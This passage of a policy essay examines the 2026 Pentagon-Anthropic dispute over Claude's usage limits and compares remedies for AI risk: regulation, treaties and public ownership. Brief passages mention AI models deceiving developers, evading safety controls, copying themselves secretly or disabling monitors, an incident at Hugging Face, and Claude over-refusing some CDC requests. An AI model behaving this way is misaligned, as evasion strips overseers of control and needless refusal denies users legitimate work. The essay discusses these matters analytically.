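None of the aims Bessent listed would limit what either country builds or let one inspect the other's data centres, but the talks could still help. In the race model, rivals become more reckless when they know how close the race is, whereas Katzke and Futerman think restraint requires each side to check what the other is doing. Warnings about accidents and advice on testing largely avoid this conflict, because a government can explain how to detect a dangerous fault without revealing how capable its best system is.

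## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a test of state coercion

A government that fears losing an AI race has a reason to demand that its companies provide their best systems on its terms. In 2026 the US government made such a demand of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and tried to punish the company when it refused. Anthropic sued, which created a detailed public record of how much pressure a government can put on an AI developer.

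### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of its work. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, among other things. They had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous warfare in which no person decides whom to kill.

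In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. The phone-records programme and the purchases of location data show why a promise to obey the law might not be enough.

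Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

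The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### The order of 27 February and the designations of March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a maker of army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government later conceded in court that no law allowed a ban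 this broad.

The formal justification came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, described Anthropic as a "hostile party" in a four-page memo and warned of hidden backdoors in Claude. Hegseth signed designations under two laws the next day. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment, "I think we are very close here."

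Two other agencies had cut off access to Claude on the day the president ordered it, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the two designations. The other designation stayed in force. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

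### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the second law. The two laws define a supply chain risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
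| Court | Lin's court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

Lin ruled that section 3252 was about hidden sabotage by an enemy, whereas Anthropic had stated its objections openly. The Pentagon had also stopped relying on its most alarming claim. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model already running on military systems, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it. Officials had skipped required steps too, such as explaining to Congress why milder measures would not work.

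Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his own powers and its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation in an opinion by Katsas. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a technology industry group, explains that they read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, the company's motive did not matter. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the majority counted training Claude not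 to do certain tasks as manipulation of its design.

The wording gives the majority some support, because "maliciously" comes before only one of the four verbs. But every software company arranges and controls how its product works, so on this reading the verb covers almost all of them. The main limit would be whether the defense secretary thinks a company's restrictions endanger national security, and courts defer to him on that.

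Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third judge, objected to this result. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop deceptive sabotage. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the D.C. Circuit saw no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and its exclusion. The majority thought Hegseth acted because the contract talks had failed. Lin thought he was retaliating, based partly on the memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

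Both courts may be partly right. Hegseth's ultimatum concerned a contract term and came before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the D.C. Circuit. But a failed negotiation does not explain why he tried to cut Anthropic off from customers whose work was unrelated to the military. That measure was before Lin but not the D.C. Circuit.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. It said the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

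Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By contrast, Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, reported that the full court recently declined to rehear a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. That case is a weak guide to Anthropic's, since four of the judges thought new government disclosures had made the facts behind the ruling out of date. No decision on Anthropic's request had been reported by early December.

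### Whether the military could rely on Claude

The Pentagon's best argument is that soldiers have to be able to trust their equipment. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail. An officer facing incoming missiles cannot ask a company whether its terms permit him to fire. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call for permission to depart from one of the restrictions.

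There was little evidence that Claude had failed the government. In 2025 it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

Removing the restrictions would not have made Claude more reliable. If Amodei was right that Claude made too many mistakes for autonomous weapons, a contract allowing that use would only have moved the decision about whether to use it in them from Anthropic to the Pentagon. The Pentagon might still have been better placed to decide, since it knows more about weapons and can run its own tests.

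Dwarkesh Patel sided with Anthropic in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, but he accepts the argument about reliability. He writes that as defense secretary he would probably have refused the deal. He compares it to a hypothetical one in which Elon Musk sells the army access to Starlink but reserves the right to cut it off during a war that Congress has not authorised. Patel thinks no military could accept that condition, however reasonable it sounds.

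This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. It can also justify keeping Claude out of a contractor's missile system, since the missile could fail whether or not the Pentagon bought the software directly, but it cannot justify forbidding the contractor to use Claude in its civilian business.

### Elected leaders and company executives

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, defended the Pentagon by arguing that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should set the limits on military power. Anduril sells to the Pentagon, so Luckey has an interest in pleasing it, but his concern is legitimate. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are vague, and a supplier that enforces them has to decide what they mean without answering to voters.

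Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, rejected the charge that it was undemocratic for a company to refuse the government. Voters choose who commands the army, but that does not oblige every citizen to sell the army whatever it wants. Elected governments also have to obey courts and constitutions, which sometimes protect people from a government that most voters support. Patel likewise denied that anyone has a duty to help an elected leader watch or punish his own citizens.

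Luckey's principle also supports having Congress set the rules for military AI. The demand for "all lawful uses" came from Hegseth, who was not elected, and no law passed by Congress required Anthropic to accept it. If Congress set the rules, elected people would have made the decision, and Anthropic would have much less reason to write its own rules. A company could still refuse to sell, but its refusal would amount to a veto only if the military had no other supplier.

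### Thompson's nuclear analogy

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks questions of rights matter less than power. He argues that no state will tolerate a private company whose power rivals its own. In a passage that Patel quotes, Thompson imagines a private company that develops nuclear weapons and tries to dictate terms to the US military, and writes that the government "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". Amodei himself compares AI with nuclear weapons when he argues against selling advanced chips to China.

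A Trump-aligned think tank made a related argument to the D.C. Circuit in November, pointing to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The more dangerous Anthropic says AI is, the harder it becomes for the company to argue that the government should leave AI companies alone.

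Thompson's claim is mainly a prediction of what states will do, and it could be accurate even if what they do is wrong. It has some historical support. Britain let the East India Company conquer and rule much of India with its own army, but took over in 1858 after a rebellion. By then the company had been a territorial power for about a century, so states can tolerate great private power while it is useful to them. Domestic courts can also stop a government from taking over companies. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills, and the Supreme Court made him give them back.

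Patel has two answers to the nuclear analogy. The first is that a bomb has one use, while AI is more like industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. Factories made chemical weapons and bombers possible, but free countries banned or controlled particular weapons rather than taking over all factories. Patel wants the same for AI, with laws against specific destructive uses such as cyberattacks.

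This answer works well for today's AI, which mostly writes text and code. It would work less well for a single system that could break into any computer and design new weapons, as Amodei expects powerful AI to do. A government can leave a chemical company's fertiliser plant in private hands and control the nerve gas, but it would be much harder to separate the peaceful and military abilities of one model.

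Patel's second answer is that about half a dozen competitors could have sold the Pentagon similar technology, so it had no need to override Anthropic's property rights. This is a strong objection to what the government did in 2026, but it depends on continued competition. If one developer pulled far ahead, it could hold the kind of power Thompson describes, and its chief executive might be able to stage a coup.

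In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. Patel agrees that private companies are poor guardians of such a technology, but he doesn't conclude that the state should take over, because he sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would be better. Thompson could be right that governments will seize decisive AI, but that might not make anyone safer.

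### How much pressure the government could apply

Patel's main complaint is that the government did more than take its business elsewhere. Ending the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the value of the whole contract. Anthropic made this estimate while suing over the damage, but the government did not rebut it.

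Most of the pressure would have come through other companies. Anthropic needs big technology companies for chips and funding, and Amazon, Google and Nvidia do business with the Pentagon. Hegseth's ban, as he worded it, would have made each of them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Patel thinks most technology companies would eventually drop the government rather than the AI, because the Pentagon accounts for a tiny part of their revenue. He may be right about a large cloud company, but a shipyard that earns 90% of its money from the navy would drop Claude immediately.

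The government can also coerce companies less openly. Patel notes that it decides on permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces competition law, and could make cutting ties with Anthropic an unspoken condition of its contracts with other firms. Lin notes that the Pentagon could have enforced Hegseth's ban, even though it was unlawful, by quietly declining to renew contracts. Such pressure is harder to challenge because there may be no order for a judge to strike down.

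The courts greatly reduced the open pressure. Lin stopped the broadest measures within a month and made her decision permanent in August. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling still lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors may have to find and report every use of Anthropic's products in that work. The firm also asks whether the same reasoning would cover a cloud company that threatens to cut off service because the government has not paid its bills.

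OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, which made it much easier for the government to do without Claude. Having other suppliers also made it less necessary to force Anthropic to cooperate, which may help to explain why Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. If every developer had refused, the government would have been more tempted to use compulsion. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google disliked what had happened and filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

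Anthropic kept its two restrictions and still grew. It went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays a CNBC interview. Michael said the next day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out things the Pentagon needed, including battlefield management and weapons development. That list is broader than the two uses in Lin's account of the negotiations. The military had continued to use Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so for a time the government depended on the company it was punishing, yet could not make it change its terms.

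A weaker company might well have given in. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits and had plenty of customers outside the government, while a start-up that sold mainly to the army would have had little choice but to comply. Companies that give in do not sue, so the public seldom learns what officials demanded of them. One company's successful resistance is therefore weak evidence of how often such pressure works.

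The dispute is even weaker evidence about countries without independent courts. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. The authorities then halted a sale of more than $30 billion of shares in his payments company, Ant Group, days before it was due to take place. No judge intervened, and Ma largely disappeared from public life. Anthropic's executives, by contrast, continued to criticise the US government in public while they prepared to sell shares in their company.

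Patel sees the dispute as a warning about giving governments new powers to regulate AI, but the officials in this case used procurement laws that Congress had written for other purposes.

### Why the case says little about loss of control

Hegseth and Amodei disagreed about which humans should set Claude's limits. Nobody in the dispute claimed that Claude was escaping human control. Even a complete win for either man would not have shown whether a much more capable system would obey.

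Michael's memo did raise one technical danger that people who mainly fear the technology would recognise. It called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, so replacing it with a competitor's model would leave the danger in place. Officials might even look for hidden faults less carefully if the new supplier agreed to everything the Pentagon asked.

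The government's demands could have made accidents more likely. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because he believed Claude was not ready for them. If Anthropic had given in, it would have allowed a use it believed to be unsafe, and state coercion would have removed a safeguard against faulty technology. The court record contains no test results showing whether Amodei was right about Claude.

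A government could also use coercion to make AI safer, for example by ordering a careless developer to stop training a dangerous model. The laws the US government used against Anthropic would be poorly suited to this because they control what the government and its contractors buy. A developer with no government business could keep training the model.

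## Whether regulation, treaties or public ownership lower the danger

Officials would need a specific law to stop a careless developer that sells nothing to the government, and they could misuse that law too. A duty to publish safety plans would give them little power over AI. A treaty on who may train it would give them much more, and owning the companies could give them more still.

### Tabarrok's case against regulation

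Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, doubts that governments would use such powers to make AI safer. His *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) applies public choice theory, which treats politicians and officials as self-interested. Tabarrok expected governments to neglect the harm from an AI catastrophe because most of it would fall on foreigners and future generations, who cannot vote in the next election. He thought governments had similarly neglected public debt and climate change. He also thought they had reasons to speed up AI, especially for their armies, and that rules for private developers would not restrain those armies.

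The Trump administration's resistance to AI rules, which it justifies by competition with China, is roughly what Tabarrok would have predicted. But governments sometimes act to prevent distant harm. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although many of the people this would protect had not been born. Industry could find affordable substitutes for those chemicals, which helped, but a substitute for the most capable AI is hard to imagine.

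Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects an AI takeover by default, replied in the comments on the essay. Anyone who expects a takeover within a few years can answer the point about elections, since the disaster would kill the voters and politicians too. Tabarrok's argument also needs a comparison with companies. A developer that causes a catastrophe can lose no more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care whether the damage is ten times its value or ten thousand times.

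### How officials could stretch the rules

Dwarkesh Patel accepts that competing companies need some way to coordinate on safety, but he calls advocates of regulation naive in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He objects that terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk" can mean whatever a government wants. Officials could call a model manipulative because it tells users that the president's tariffs are a mistake. They could also call a model that refuses to help prosecute the president's enemies an autonomy risk, since it disobeys people.

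The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" in the Anthropic case makes this easier to believe. Patel admits that some regulation is inevitable and that he does not know how to design rules that a power-hungry leader would not want to exploit.

### What a narrow law looks like

Legislators can make a law harder to abuse by defining its terms. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report on each new model before they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

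California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A model that criticises tariffs would not meet this definition. An official who stretched the definition could demand reports and seek fines but could not decide which models the public may use, because SB 53 gives California no power to block a model.

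Narrow definitions can leave out real dangers. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it injures or kills someone, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground, though it might have under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it does nothing about the surveillance that Patel fears. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

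### Tests and the power to block a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that disclosure laws, which Anthropic had supported, were no longer enough. He wants the United States to regulate AI models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Models above a computing threshold would have to pass tests by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block models that failed.

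He tries to limit this power by tying it to those four dangers and by calling for protection against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers would be somewhat more independent of politicians, but a government that can withdraw a tester's authorisation could still put pressure on it. "Loss of control" is the weakest of the four limits. Hostile officials could use it against a model that refuses an unlawful order, unless the law defined the term by behaviour such as copying itself in secret or disabling its monitors.

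A more precise law would give officials less room for abuse but would also be more likely to miss a new danger. Amodei writes, from experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, those that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95% of its effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Such mistakes would take longer to fix in a law, since Congress may need years to rewrite one and a company can rewrite its policy in weeks.

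He also proposes limits on the state. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying bulk personal data to avoid getting a warrant. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. These measures would address much of what Patel fears, but Congress could pass the power to block models without the limits on the government.

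Anthropic also has a commercial interest in compulsory tests, since a large company can afford them more easily than a small rival. The computing threshold would exempt the smallest developers, but not one just becoming able to compete.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose a much lighter approach. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and executives of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

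Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure problems get fixed. The accord does not set a common test or appoint an auditor, so each company can choose its own auditor and hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the findings.

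The accord gives officials almost no legal power to abuse, which should please people who fear the state. Trump called it "morally binding", but the public has no legal remedy if a company ignores it. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer that breaks its published safety framework risks a fine. The accord's outside auditors could still be useful, because SB 53 does not require any. Legislators could make the auditors' best methods compulsory.

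### Limits on who may build AI

Some AI safety advocates want to go further and let only a few organisations build powerful AI, by requiring licences or banning open models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations remaining in control of it. They think the main dangers come from how people use AI, such as to attack computer networks, undermine democracy and exploit workers, and that concentrating AI in a few hands would make several of these worse.

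Restrictions would also create single points of failure. If thousands of hospitals and banks rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if a thief leaked the model. Narayanan and Kapoor add that criminals can ignore licences and that training gets cheaper every year, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive.

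They would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to limit harm when something goes wrong. Their proposals include early-warning systems, rules for reporting accidents, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and wide access to AI for people who defend computer systems. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or a misaligned agent. So resilience is one of the few remedies that people can support without first deciding whether states or the technology is more dangerous.

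Other measures require a choice between risks. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and competition, but concede that these could "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". They recommend both cautiously, with a readiness to change course. That is reasonable if AI develops slowly enough for people to notice mistakes, but nobody can recall an open model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

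### What MIRI's draft treaty would monitor

People who expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable want to stop everyone from building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead it, and the halt might last for decades. It would limit how much computing a developer can use to train a model:

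| Computing operations | Rule for new models |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations as the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, but retraining one with more than 10²³ operations would be illegal.

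To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, they would have to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. So someone with a smaller, hidden group could break the ban only very slowly.

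A country that broke the rules openly, or refused to join, would face export controls and sanctions. If these failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work, which could include sabotage or military force. The draft is stricter here than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which several countries refused to join or left so that they could build nuclear weapons. MIRI's researchers think even one superintelligence would be too many.

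In late 2025 they believed their plan was technically sufficient, but they warned that AI progress could undermine it. The plan would control training far more tightly than the use of finished models. If an existing system could already cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control who runs it, which would be more invasive. They also acknowledged that governments lacked the political will for such a treaty, and the American and Chinese talks of autumn 2026 have not changed that.

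### Whether checking chips means watching people

Checking chips would at first require little surveillance of ordinary people. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents from signs such as their size and power use. To find smaller groups of chips, police could check sales records and interview technicians who build data centres. Hardly any individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, so inspectors would have no reason to enter most homes.

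Better training methods would change this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. After three years of such progress, 16 of these chips could train in 27 days a model that would take them two years today. Eventually an ordinary computer might be enough, and the treaty could then work only if governments watched what people did at home. The researchers doubt such surveillance would be possible and consider it morally undesirable.

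To address this, they would also ban research into better methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would monitor these researchers through interviews, intelligence gathering and rewards for whistleblowers. The treaty would protect most people's privacy by restricting what a small group may study. This would require far less surveillance than Bostrom's Panopticon, but a researcher who criticised the government would have good reason to worry that it was reading her messages.

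The head of the treaty's technical body could also widen the range of banned research immediately for up to 30 days if delay posed a security risk. After that, both the United States and China would have to agree to the change. Neither government could change the treaty alone, but either could still use it as a pretext for harassing its own scientists.

MIRI's researchers accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if someone did build an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but much weaker for anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will develop like earlier technologies. If they are right, the treaty would create a new system of control to prevent something that was not going to happen.

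The treaty's halt would also let governments keep using existing AI models for surveillance. Patel's estimate for watching every camera in America is based on a model that anyone could already download in early 2026.

### Thiel's fear of a world state

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, thinks people worry too much about catastrophe and too little about what they might accept to prevent it. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said the usual political answer to nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI is world government. He warned that a leader could gain total power by talking constantly about disaster. Thiel, who is a Christian, compared this to people submitting to the Antichrist out of fear of Armageddon.

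Bostrom has argued for global governance, so Thiel did not invent the idea he is attacking. His fear of a world state deserves attention even if such a state is unlikely, because it would have no foreign rival to bring it down. But eighty years of fear about nuclear war have not produced a world state. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control the most dangerous atomic work, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Later treaties limited particular weapons but left each country with its own army and government.

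MIRI's draft is more like those treaties than a world state. It covers only AI, and the United States and China could each veto a decision. The two countries would still gain great power over others, because only members could own large numbers of AI chips.

Fear has more often strengthened governments at home, as it did when Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Thiel's warning is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments do to their own citizens, and software like Palantir's could help them do it. When Douthat put a similar point to him, Thiel denied that he was building tools for such a ruler.

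### Public shares in AI companies

A government can own part of an AI company without running it. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a Cato Institute count of the companies in which the US government acquired stakes during Trump's second term, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. In June 2026 Trump said that "pieces could be given to the American public" so that people would benefit from AI and like it better. In July Sam Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

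Trump has since become more open to the idea. He told the New York Post in November that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia. In an interview with Time, he firmly rejected nationalising the leading AI developers but said he might take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger public stake in a bill announced on 18 June (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would have to give half their shares to a public fund, and those with other businesses would have to separate those from their AI business. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, initially about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American. Paying every American $1,000 would use almost all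 of that, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also promises.

The fund would also vote its shares to block decisions that harm the public and press for ones that help. Its seven commissioners would include experts on AI safety, privacy and labour. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, says the president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. This is a better safeguard than letting a president choose alone, but its strength would depend largely on whether the president could dismiss commissioners who resisted him.

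The fund's control might weaken over time, however. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares every year to make its payments, and its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% after ten years.

David Sacks objected to the bill before Sanders formally introduced it. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and lead to a "central government AI" that could rewrite history, watch Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks expected officials to turn it against conservatives.

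This objection applies more to shares that carry votes than to shares that only pay dividends. With half the votes, a politically loyal commission could influence who sits on a company's board and, through the board, what its models tell people. But keeping shares in private hands would not end the fusion that Sacks fears, because the government can also influence companies it doesn't own. In November, Trump publicly backed Jensen Huang's return as head of Nvidia, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks after dismissing him, allegedly under intense White House lobbying.

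Even non-voting shares would give the government a reason to be lenient with the companies. If it owned half of a developer worth $2 trillion, a safety delay that reduced the company's value by 10% would cost the government $100 billion. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by CBS News, compares a government in this position to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Like oil states, a state that lived off AI dividends would also need its taxpayers less.

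Mollenkamp (2026) wrote in June, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, that the bill was unlikely to pass under Republicans. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill, and companies would probably argue in court that the "tax" takes their property without compensation. Congress may first examine the stakes the government already owns, most of which Trump acquired without asking lawmakers.

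### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the government to go beyond owning shares. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would bring its leading AI researchers into a secret national project. The companies might keep their names and work under contract, as weapons makers do. He compared leaving the work to private companies to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He argued that a start-up could not protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that an elected president, constrained by long-established laws and courts, was a safer commander than a company chief. He also argued that a single project with a secure lead could use some of that lead to make the system safe.

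By early December 2026 no such project existed, and Trump had told Time that he would not nationalise the developers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports Aschenbrenner's view that the government would want to command the technology. It also weakens his case for trusting the chain of command, because a court found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. Secrecy that keeps out spies can also hide accidents, as it did with the leak at Sverdlovsk.

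Patel thinks competition makes a government takeover unnecessary, but agrees that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be a private company. A national project might create such an organisation by merging the leading developers.

### The remedies compared

Each remedy reduces some dangers and may make others worse:

| Remedy | Danger it reduces | Danger it may increase |
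|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Accidents that companies' own checks would catch | False confidence in auditors whom the companies choose |
| Disclosure law such as SB 53 | Risks and accidents that companies would otherwise hide | Effort wasted on paperwork that misses new dangers |
| Compulsory tests with a power to block models | Release of models that could help attackers or escape control | Political punishment of companies and models that refuse orders |
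| Limits on who may build AI | Misuse by criminals and small groups | Concentrated power and flaws shared by everyone who relies on the same model |
| Resilience, including open models | Damage from attacks and accidents, whoever causes them | Spread of AI that nobody can recall |
| MIRI's treaty | Loss of control and a race between states | Surveillance of researchers and dominance by two governments |
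| Public shares without votes | Poverty if AI replaces people's work | Lax regulation by a government that profits from AI |
| Public shares with votes | Company power that voters cannot check | Political control of what AI tells people |
| Government project | Theft by spies and a coup by a company chief | A coup from inside the project, hidden accidents and a faster race abroad |

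## How the two risks compare in probability, severity and permanence

Most of these remedies reduce one danger but increase the other, so choosing between them requires some idea of how large each danger is. Forecasters have estimated both, but hardly any two estimates measure the same thing.

### Surveys and forecasts

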